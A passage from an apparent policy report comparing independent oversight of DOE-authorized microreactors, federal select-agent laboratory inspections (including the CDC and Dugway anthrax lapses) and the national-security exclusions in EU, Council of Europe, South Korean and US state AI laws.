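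| Radiant, Kaleidos | Idaho National Laboratory | In readiness review |
| Last Energy, pilot reactor | Texas A&M's RELLIS campus | Awaiting readiness review |

DOE said it had beaten President Trump's target with four reactors by July 4. But Trump had asked for a programme outside the national laboratories, and three of the four were at a national laboratory, so on a literal reading only Valar's reactor met the deadline. Freedom Bunker counts seven new microreactor designs in 2026 because it includes two experiments at a government centre in Nevada, one by Los Alamos and one by Westinghouse.

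Reaching criticality is an achievement for companies that had bare ground or drawings a year earlier, but it is an early step. Antares, Valar and Deployable all announced zero-power tests, in which a reactor makes almost no heat. These tests check the physics of the core, but engineers learn little from them about how the cooling system or the fuel will behave after months at full power. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports the programme, similarly argues that these reactors are prototypes whose value lies in finding problems before a company builds its first commercial plant.

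DOE claimed more in its announcement of the Antares test (2026), saying that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Antares has since taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

In February, while his own staff were still reviewing the applications, Wright promised that "we will have multiple nuclear reactors critical" before July 4. His staff would have known what answer he wanted, as the AEC's reviewers would have after their chairman went to the Fermi 1 groundbreaking.

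### Taking the results to the NRC

A company that wants to sell electricity to ordinary customers still needs an NRC licence. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from reactors that DOE or the Defense Department has authorized. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh aimed for the agency to review a new design in about 18 months and a repeat design in 12. The NRC took almost 42 months to review an earlier small reactor design by the company NuScale.

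Trump's order had asked for more deference, telling the NRC to look "solely" at risks from new uses of a design and not revisit those DOE or the Defense Department had already addressed. The NRC wrote in the final rule that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that the rule could bypass civilian oversight in practice, partly because some military test data might be classified. Valar and Deep Fission, both in the pilot programme, supported the rule.

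The rule took effect on November 25, too recently for anyone to have obtained a licence under it. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported that separate, voluntary guidance for such applications took effect two days earlier.

Reusing good data is reasonable, since repeating a sound experiment wastes time. Ponangi and Lutz describe an October 2025 agreement that also lets NRC staff observe DOE's safety reviews, so they can see how DOE reached its conclusions. But an NRC reviewer with a short deadline might accept a DOE judgement that needed more scrutiny. That risk depends on whether the NRC has enough experienced people and whether they feel free to disagree.

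### The NRC under pressure

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman, after Hanson had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence. According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The White House said at the time that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The law that created the NRC allows removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and three House Democrats called the firing illegal. The White House later replied that commissioners "can be fired just like any other appointee".

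In their letter, summarized in the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), the House members also cited reports that an official on loan from DOE had told NRC leaders to "rubber stamp" reactors that DOE or the Defense Department had approved. The members asked Wright whether he had ordered this and whether the pilot reactors were in fact demonstration reactors.

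ProPublica found firmer evidence of DOE's attitude in records of a meeting in Idaho that summer. Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer carrying out the orders, told colleagues there, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." DOE later made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy. The remark shows what one influential official expected, not that the NRC obeyed. The October rule, with its promise of independent review, is some evidence that the NRC did not simply follow DOE's instructions.

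ProPublica counted more than 400 people who had left the NRC since Trump took office, with heavy losses among reactor safety staff and people with ten or more years of experience. The agency hired nearly 60 people in the administration's first year, compared with nearly 350 in Biden's last. The remaining staff also had to rewrite the agency's rules. Power Magazine reported 33 active rulemakings at an agency that usually completes three to six a year. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "interns and fellows" would replace the most senior people. In November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC had withheld.

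The administration replies that the old NRC protected people from tiny risks at great cost, and that the country needs the power. A DOE spokesperson told ProPublica that the department was "committed to the highest standards of safety", and Nieh said of the new rule, "This is not a shortcut". Some people outside government agree that the NRC was too slow, though others blame the shortage of new plants on the difficulty of financing them. Even if it was too slow, firing a commissioner and losing veteran reviewers are poor ways to speed up careful work.

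### How far the exemption can stretch

Congress meant section 110's exemption from licensing for the government's own work, but a private company can now seek it by signing an agreement with DOE. The company builds the reactor with its own money and uses the results to seek a commercial licence. DOE has accepted privately owned reactors and has authorized reactors away from its laboratories.

The purpose test rules out some projects, but the executive branch largely decides what counts as research unless a court or Congress intervenes. The restriction on selling power is firmer. Trump's research finding covers only reactors that produce no commercial electricity, and section 202 leaves the NRC in charge of demonstration reactors that run on a utility system. A company therefore can't supply a town with electricity with only DOE's approval.

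A reactor that powers a data centre is a harder case. Aalo plans a second reactor at the Idaho laboratory that would power a data centre on the site in 2027. If DOE authorizes it, the department will have to explain why that electricity isn't commercial or rely on Executive Order 14299, which covers AI infrastructure on DOE land but can't override section 202. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance notes that the Atomic Energy Act also provides for test reactors to sell some electricity, if the sales are incidental to their operation.

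The Defense Department has more latitude, because its exemption covers reactors for "military purposes" and might allow it to sell a limited amount of electricity off base, according to Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026). In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run microreactors at its bases under Army permits. The armed forces can still choose an NRC licence instead, as the Air Force plans to do for a microreactor at Eielson base in Alaska.

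## Federal pathogen laboratories inspected by other federal agencies

Federal pathogen laboratories, including the Army's, may not keep the most dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax or Ebola virus, without a certificate from the Federal Select Agent Program. They generally cannot avoid this requirement, whereas a reactor start-up can avoid an NRC licence by signing an agreement with DOE. In 2019 the programme stopped work with these pathogens at the Army's main biological research institute. But the programme's inspectors are also federal employees, and some work for the same department as the laboratories they inspect.

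### A registration that works like a licence

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that US law lists as severe threats to people, animals or plants. Congress first told the government to regulate them in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The early rules covered only transfers between laboratories, but Congress extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) counted 66 listed agents and 276 registered laboratories.

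Two agencies run the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), regulates agents that threaten people. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten crops or livestock, such as foot-and-mouth virus. Anthrax kills cattle and people, so a laboratory that works with it may register with either agency. CDC had 238 of the 276 registrations.

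To register, a laboratory applies to one of the two agencies, and the FBI checks its staff. Inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. The laboratory must name a "responsible official" who answers for compliance, and it writes its own safety and security plans. It needs further approval to add an agent or open a new room. Approval of a major change could take a year or more, and one laboratory told GAO it had lost a research grant while waiting.

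Inspectors visit at least once more between renewals, and they can arrive without notice. One or two inspectors may be able to cover a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks. They read the plans and training records, look at the rooms, interview staff and count vials.

If inspectors find serious violations, the programme can propose a corrective plan. It can also suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration, which makes further work with the agents illegal. Registration therefore has the main features of a licence: prior permission, inspection and a power to stop the work.

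Inspections cover only what laboratories declare, however. In July 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room that the Food and Drug Administration used on the NIH campus. Inspectors of registered laboratories had no reason to look there.

### Who inspects whom

Both CDC and APHIS own laboratories that need registration. Under an agreement they signed in 2012 and have since revised, each agency leads the inspections of the other's laboratories.

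| Owner of the laboratory | Agency that leads the inspection | Same department as the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | APHIS | No, though CDC inspectors take part |
| APHIS | CDC | No |
| Other Agriculture Department agencies | CDC or APHIS | Yes, when APHIS leads |
| NIH | CDC | Yes, both belong to HHS |
| Army | CDC, at both of the Army laboratories discussed below | No |

APHIS leads inspections of CDC's own laboratories, but CDC inspectors go along because they know more about human diseases. Some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge, so the lead inspector may rely on the judgement of someone who works for the agency being inspected.

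CDC and NIH both answer to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who would hear from both agencies about a suspension. CDC officials nonetheless saw no conflict in leading inspections of NIH, since the two are separate. An Army laboratory and its CDC inspectors have no common superior below the President, so the inspectors are more independent of military laboratories than of NIH.

### GAO's test of independence

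GAO judged the programme against five standards it had earlier used for nuclear safety and for oil and gas: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement authority. GAO defines an independent overseer as one that is "structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees". The programme did not meet that standard because its two halves belong to CDC and APHIS, which both have registered laboratories. Many of the 18 experts GAO convened doubted that the programme could be fully independent when it inspected either agency.

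CDC and APHIS had already taken steps to separate their inspectors from their laboratories. In 2003 CDC moved its inspectors into an office that had no registered laboratories, and in 2013 APHIS began rearranging its reporting lines. In nearly every case, inspectors and laboratories in the same agency reported to different managers until close to the top of the agency. One group of APHIS laboratories shared a division with the APHIS inspectors, but it was registered with CDC.

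The agencies did not always follow their agreement. In March 2015 they amended it so that CDC would lead inspections of every laboratory the Agriculture Department owned, but APHIS still led at least three of these inspections later that year. In May it inspected a laboratory run jointly by APHIS scientists and the Agricultural Research Service, another of the department's agencies. In November it inspected a laboratory that belonged to the Research Service, and in December one of its own. Officials said they had overlooked the amendment, which is believable, but a safeguard against conflicts of interest offers little protection if the people bound by it can overlook it.

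GAO made 11 recommendations. One was for APHIS alone, and the other ten were five requests made separately to both agencies. GAO has since closed all 11 as implemented.

| What GAO asked for | What the agencies did |
|---|---|
| Document the APHIS inspectors' direct line to the head of APHIS | Wrote a procedure in April 2018 that includes monthly meetings |
| Make sure each agency follows the agreement on who leads inspections | Adopted a joint procedure in December 2017 and began checking the lead agency before and after each visit |
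| Regularly assess the risks of the programme's structure | Commissioned an outside review, which made eight recommendations in March 2019, and acted on several by September 2020 |
| Identify the riskiest laboratory activities and aim inspections at them | Began scheduling inspections by scores for each laboratory's registration and past compliance |
| Decide what to tell laboratories about incidents and violations | Chose in May 2018 to share common violations, equipment failures and good practices |
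| Plan staffing and training jointly | Assessed both, and developed joint courses for inspectors by September 2020 |

Two of these fixes are narrower than the problems they address. The 2017 procedure requires CDC to lead inspections only of laboratories that APHIS owns, whereas the 2015 amendment covered the whole Agriculture Department. The November 2015 inspection, which broke the old agreement, would comply with the new procedure. The risk scores rank laboratories by size, agents and past violations, which is useful but doesn't show which activities inside a laboratory are the most dangerous.

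None of GAO's 11 recommendations was to move the programme out of CDC and APHIS. The agencies could therefore carry out all of them and keep the structure that had failed GAO's test.

### The anthrax exposure at CDC in 2014

On June 5, 2014, scientists in CDC's bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid while testing a faster way to identify germs. They put a little of the treated material on a plate to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so they sent the material to laboratories where staff worked with less protection. On June 13, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

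CDC first estimated that about 75 employees might have been exposed, and later counts passed 80. Many took antibiotics, and nobody fell ill.

Because the laboratory belonged to CDC, APHIS led the investigation. Its inspectors found expired disinfectant and anthrax in unlocked refrigerators, so inspection by another agency did produce embarrassing findings. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that CDC halted shipments of its most hazardous biological materials on July 11. CDC also disclosed that its influenza laboratory had sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. CDC's director ordered the halt himself, much as the director of Los Alamos had stopped work at PF-4 a year earlier.

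According to Grant's *CDC Reassigns Lab Regulation Chief*, CDC later replaced the head of its select agent division after these lapses and another involving Ebola. Because CDC does both research and regulation, the same leaders deal with the embarrassment of laboratory incidents and choose the regulator. This helps explain the otherwise odd fact that a regulator lost his job over incidents in CDC's research laboratories.

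The enforcement that followed was weak. When a laboratory fails to kill a pathogen completely before sending it out, the programme can refer the case to the HHS inspector general, who can impose fines. GAO found that the programme had referred various laboratories, but not for two such incidents at HHS laboratories in 2014. The Atlanta exposure was very probably one of the two, since it was the same kind of incident, at an HHS laboratory, in the same year. The two omissions suggest favouritism, but they could also be due to disorganisation, since GAO found that the programme's referrals were inconsistent in general and followed no written criteria.

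### Twelve years of live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, tests defences against chemical and biological weapons. Its laboratory also supplied other laboratories with dead anthrax for developing detectors. Staff killed the spores with gamma radiation and then tested a small part of each batch for survivors.

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these supposedly dead samples and told CDC. Dugway had been shipping live spores for 12 years to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. A Pentagon review found live spores in more than half of the batches that Dugway still held. About 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, most of them at an American air base in South Korea. According to agency documents cited by GAO, nobody was infected.

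Dugway was registered throughout those 12 years. On a three-year cycle, its registration would have come up for renewal about four times, with an inspection each time. The inspectors worked for a different department and had full access to the site, so a lack of independence can't explain why they missed the problem.

The rules they enforced are a better explanation. Congress had created the programme to stop terrorists from getting pathogens, and its inspectors concentrated on security. They spent hours counting vials, and some checked that a "Rob" in the laboratory's records matched a registered "Robert". Several of GAO's experts thought the counting pointless, since a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, when reporting became compulsory.

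Nobody in the programme tested whether Dugway's method of killing spores worked. Officials considered this the laboratory's job. APHIS officials also pointed out that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock, but less easily tell whether staff work safely every day. Inspectors will therefore tend to check what is easy to check. Revised regulations in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents.

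CDC suspended Dugway's registration at the end of August 2015, but Dugway paid no fine. Days after the suspension, the Secretary of the Army halted similar work at nine military laboratories while they reviewed their procedures. An Army investigation recommended holding 12 people accountable, including a brigadier general who had once commanded Dugway.

### The order that stopped work at Fort Detrick

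The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies vaccines and treatments for diseases such as Ebola and plague. Some of its laboratories operate at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, where staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

The institute sterilized its laboratory wastewater in a steam plant until a storm flooded the plant in May 2018. It resumed work with a chemical system instead. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found that the new system was leaking and did not meet federal standards. Some workers had also missed required training or ignored procedures. One had entered a room without breathing protection while colleagues worked with infected monkeys, and another had propped open a door while removing hazardous waste.

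In July CDC ordered the institute to stop its select agent work and suspended its registration. The institute said that nobody had fallen ill and that nothing dangerous had escaped. CDC allowed part of the work to resume that November and the rest in late March 2020, about eight months after the order.

A civilian health agency stopped much of the work at a military laboratory without needing the Defense Secretary's permission. The order came within weeks of the inspection, whereas the pause at PF-4 came eight years after NNSA's first findings.

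The comparison somewhat favors CDC, because the institute does research, and delaying a vaccine study alarms fewer people in Washington than delaying a warhead. CDC officials could also be fairly confident that no President would intervene over a leaking wastewater system. It is much harder to say whether they could have kept a pit factory shut for eight months. Still, national security did not exempt the laboratory from the rules, and the Army fixed the problems and waited for approval like any other registrant.

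The public learned of the order in August, from news reports. CDC declined to explain the decision, citing national security, and details of the findings came out months later through a records request. This is normal for the programme, which can by law refuse to release much of its information and does not disclose where registered laboratories are, which agents they hold or what rules they broke. Since 2016 the programme has published yearly totals of reported losses and releases. The Fort Detrick institute voluntarily posts some information about its own incidents.

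There are good reasons to keep a list of anthrax stores secret, but they apply less to information about a leaking pipe that the laboratory has since repaired. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes its findings on a warhead factory with the building's name removed.

### Penalties for federal and other laboratories

On paper, federal laboratories face nearly the same penalties as other laboratories. The 2002 law allows fines of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for a laboratory, and it counts federal agencies among the "persons" the departments may fine. The departments therefore have Congress's explicit consent to fine federal agencies, which other regulators often lack. The FBI can also investigate individuals, who face up to five years in prison.

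GAO reported that by 2017 neither HHS nor USDA had fined a federal laboratory, and the HHS inspector general had decided not to. The inspector general's office reasoned that a fine would bring the government no net money and that corrective plans do more to improve compliance. The first reason is sound, but the second would apply equally to universities, which do pay fines. Texas A&M paid $1 million in 2008 after it failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis in its laboratory and that others had been exposed to Q fever. APHIS, unlike the HHS inspector general, said it would consider fining a federal laboratory.

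The programme therefore has few effective sanctions against a federal laboratory other than suspending its registration. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory, presumably Dugway. This isn't clear evidence of leniency, because most registered laboratories are not federal. The programme has since suspended the registration of a prominent federal institution, Fort Detrick.

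Suspension is also the most effective penalty between agencies, because no transfer of money could restore the eight months of research time the institute lost. But it is too severe for small violations, so a federal laboratory that is merely careless may face only an improvement plan.

In June 2017 CDC and the HHS inspector general agreed criteria for referrals. That September the programme adopted a guide that matches enforcement options to the severity of violations, whichever agency inspects. These changes should make it harder to overlook another incident at an HHS laboratory, though the inspector general could still decline to fine the laboratory.

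### The programme since 2025

CDC and APHIS still each run part of the programme. CDC's *Reorganization of the Office of Readiness and Response* (2023) renamed the division that runs CDC's part from the Division of Select Agents and Toxins to the Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance. Revised rules that took effect in January 2025 shortened the list of agents, removing its three species of *Brucella* bacteria, among others.

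Staffing is the bigger worry. CDC's workforce fell by 20 to 25 percent in about a year through layoffs, resignations and retirements, according to the Associated Press' *CDC pauses dozens of types of lab testing during evaluation* (2026). The rabies and poxvirus laboratories lost about half their staff. Those figures don't show how many select agent inspectors left, but the programme already had little spare capacity. In 2017 CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. Late inspection reports can also delay the correction of faults. In 2016 more than a quarter of CDC's reports missed the 30-day target, and one took 224 working days.

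The cuts also reached a fellowship that CDC created about ten years earlier to remedy its laboratory safety failures. WABE's *Layoffs hit many at CDC lab program* reported that the agency was losing most of the fellowship's scientists. The cuts affected people who make laboratories safer from the inside, and possibly also those who inspect them from outside.

In April 2025 HHS halted research at another Fort Detrick laboratory, the Integrated Research Facility, which NIH runs. HHS said problems with contract staff had compromised safety. In this case the department that owned the laboratory stopped the work itself. Operators can do that under any system of oversight, but outsiders can't rely on them to do it.

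### The case for an independent biosafety agency

Several groups want to replace this arrangement. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024) proposed putting the scattered rules on accidents and deliberate misuse under one independent agency. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) said the agency should be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. That would rule out housing it in HHS or Agriculture, for the same reason that Congress took reactor licensing away from the AEC. A congressional commission on biotechnology and NTI (2025), a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, also recommended a new body.

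Besides the conflict of interest, they object that the programme covers only a list of agents, and many dangerous experiments involve germs that aren't on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* found no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. Federal policy and guidance generally don't cover privately funded research either. A company could use its own money to create a worrying new virus without being inspected, unless the virus was on the list.

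In Britain, by contrast, the regulator owns none of the laboratories it oversees. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, oversees all laboratories that work with hazardous pathogens, including 434 high-containment ones in 2017. It took on the job after a smallpox outbreak in 1978. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in Surrey and infected cattle nearby. The farming department had licensed work with the virus there and was a major funder of the research. After a review, the government moved inspections for animal diseases to HSE too. A separate counter-terrorism office oversees security, so HSE's inspectors can concentrate on the kind of failure that went unnoticed at Dugway.

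There are also some good arguments for the American arrangement. Inspectors can ask CDC scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and the programme can get extra money from its parent agencies when it runs short. CDC officials told GAO that having the inspectors in an emergency-response office helped them react quickly to the Dugway shipments. A new agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists and could lose some of them in the move. It might also be slower than the present programme, whose delays already cause laboratories to lose grants.

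Smaller changes could address the conflict of interest itself. Switzerland, where the regulator also shares a department with a laboratory, permanently handed that laboratory's inspections to another jurisdiction. The United States could similarly have APHIS inspect NIH, although APHIS would need more people who understand human diseases. This would not extend the law to unlisted germs or private research, so I would not expect it to satisfy anyone whose main concern is coverage.

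Supporters of reform also disagree about what an agency should do. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, criticized rules that are "top-down, rigid, and reactive" and that concentrate on approving research proposals. He wanted flexible oversight throughout a project, led from the top of the federal government. The Heritage Foundation, in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, instead focused on funding decisions. It wanted an independent commission to have the final say over grants for experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious.

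### What Congress and the White House have done

Congress had not created an independent biosafety agency by late 2026. The bill closest to Heritage's idea, the Risky Research Review Act, would set up a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review among the options before Congress, along with an outright ban on federal funding for this research.

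Senator Tom Cotton introduced a broader bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. It would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also order an assessment of federal biosecurity oversight and a plan to fix the gaps. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcomed the 90-day deadline for the assessment, which they hoped would lead to a central oversight body. But the bill would not create that body, and the executive branch would carry out the plan only as far as existing law allowed.

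The White House has acted through funding instead. In July 2026 it issued a policy that ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that could make them more harmful. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hinder work on outbreaks, and argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. Agencies were due to put the policy into effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The funding agencies will set up a government board to review proposals that may fall under the ban, but the board will only advise the agency considering the grant.

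## National-security exclusions in AI laws and proposals

When Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens in 2002, it included federal agencies among the "persons" the law covered. AI legislation mostly treats government differently. The European and South Korean laws contain a national-security exclusion, a clause that exempts military, defence or intelligence activity. The main American laws and bills have no exclusion that broad, but their definitions of "developer" probably leave out government agencies.

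### The EU exclusion depends on purpose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose models. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that companies market, or that anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity".

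The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the EU AI Act's military exclusion. Under Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, the Act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and the police, and the company must comply. The exclusion also applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military, so an army can use an ordinary commercial product for military planning without bringing that use under the Act, while the seller keeps its duties for the product.

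The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it also covers contractors. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the example of a private company that an intelligence agency hires to run live facial recognition. The Act doesn't apply to the company's work if the purpose is to gather intelligence. But an agency isn't exempt merely because it is a security agency. The Act covers police work and the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

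The American nuclear exemption also covers contractors, but only under an agreement with a particular department. The EU exclusion requires neither an agreement nor a finding by any authority, so a supplier that believes its system is purely military can treat it as excluded unless a regulator notices and objects.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of EU law. The court has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance from terrorism. It has held that road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security. The court lets governments define their essential security interests, but they can't escape EU law just by invoking them.

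*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the wording of the military exclusion.

Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A civilian company can therefore train even a dangerous model in Europe without needing approval under the Act. A nuclear operator, by contrast, needs a licence before starting a reactor.

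### One model with several kinds of customer

Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to banks, hospitals and a defence ministry. Because the model is on the EU market, the company must document it and, if it is among the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks. Selling to the ministry doesn't remove these duties.

The ministry uses the model to build a tool that sorts intelligence reports and suggests military targets. The Act does not cover this tool, even if the company adapts it for the ministry, because the exclusion applies whether or not a tool is modified or privately owned.

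Then a police force borrows the tool for a month to look for burglary suspects. The Act now applies, even though the use is temporary, and the police must make sure the tool complies, unless it already does. To show compliance, they might need records of how the ministry tested the tool and what data went into it, which the ministry may have classified or never kept.

Finally, the company trains a second model that only the ministry may use. The wording is less clear here, because the military exclusion in Article 2 refers to "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could argue that a purely military model is still subject to the duties for general-purpose models. That argument would probably fail, since Article 2 also protects member states' powers over national security, but better drafting would have prevented it.

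In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou pointed out that a company selling to both civilian and security customers might need one version of its model that complies with the Act and another that doesn't, and she doubted that this would be profitable. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own systems, so she expected many to depend on commercial products. If she is right, the EU's rules will apply to many of the underlying models even where they can't cover the military use. But a defence ministry with a large enough budget could pay for a separate model.

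### A convention that starts with government

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature on September 5, 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States and others signed it that day, according to the European Commission (2025).

Unlike the AI Act, which starts from products, the convention starts from the use of public power. Article 3 requires each country to apply the convention to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf" (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that a private company working under a public contract counts as acting on the government's behalf. Countries have more freedom over how they deal with other companies.

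Two exceptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention exclude much of a government's most sensitive work. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organization's business, so the exclusion is weak evidence of how they judged the risks of military AI.

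The convention, too, covers the civilian uses of a system that also has military ones. It covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who called the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether they could be enforced effectively.

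The convention won't fill the AI Act's gap on national security. The EU plans to implement the convention mainly through the Act, which also excludes national security, according to a document published by EU Monitor.

### South Korea leaves the boundary to a decree

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, often called the AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and took effect on January 22, 2026. It was the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. It focuses on "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare, energy and public services, and leaves most providers unregulated, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains.

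Article 4 excludes AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree, according to a summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. "Solely" has much the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU law. The important difference is the decree. It can make the exclusion clearer to suppliers, who in the EU have to judge their own purpose. But it also lets the executive, which runs the armed forces and intelligence services, define which of its own projects are exempt. Civil-society groups objected to the exemption during debate on the law, and APC (2025), an international digital-rights network, lists it among the law's controversial features.

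### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. None of these laws requires a licence, so a developer doesn't need state approval before training or releasing a model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, explain how they applied it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

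SB 53 doesn't name public agencies as developers. California courts generally read a word like "person" as excluding government bodies if including them would interfere with the government's sovereign powers. The revenue test makes coverage even less likely, because Congress funds defence and intelligence agencies, and they have little that would count as gross revenue.

Contractors are in a different position because laws that regulate companies can still apply to them when they build models for the Pentagon. SB 53 nevertheless makes several allowances for federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer can redact its published documents to protect national security, though it must keep the full versions for five years. The law also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract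 between a developer and a federal agency.

That last allowance could let the Pentagon narrow a state safety law by choosing what to put in a contract. If the contract forbade a company to disclose any incident involving a classified model, the company could argue that it need not report such an incident to California. It would still owe the state its ordinary reports on commercial models, because those would not conflict with the contract.

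New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach closely after amendments in 2026. Large developers must also file information about themselves with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The filings give the office a list of the companies it oversees, but no power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties on developers without requiring a licence.

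### What a state can't make Washington do

Even a state law that named federal agencies probably wouldn't bind them. Under the Constitution, states can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly agrees. The Supreme Court applied this even to driving licences in 1920, when it held in *Johnson v. Maryland* that a postal employee didn't need one from Maryland to drive a mail truck.

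The rule also covers facilities that can harm their neighbours. Kentucky tried to make federal sites, including a uranium enrichment plant, get state air-pollution permits. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress had required federal sites to meet pollution standards but had not clearly required them to get state permits. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year to consent to state permits. It later passed a similar clause giving states power over hazardous waste at DOE sites, but it has not passed one for AI.

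States have more power over contractors, but a licence is again the hardest thing to require. In 1956 the Supreme Court overturned Arkansas's conviction of a builder that had worked on an Air Force base without a state contractor's licence. The federal government had already chosen the builder, and the state couldn't overrule that choice. A state that tried to license a model commissioned by the Pentagon would face a similar objection.

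A general reporting duty is easier to defend in court, because states can usually apply neutral rules to federal suppliers if the rules don't single out federal work or obstruct it. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for sick federal contract workers at Hanford to win compensation, because the law treated the federal government's contractors worse than other employers. SB 53 applies to commercial developers in general, so it should survive that test. It would be more vulnerable if California used it to demand classified details of a federal project.

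### Federal proposals and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a one-page framework under which an independent oversight body would issue federal licences to companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. The framework didn't address models that the government might build for itself.

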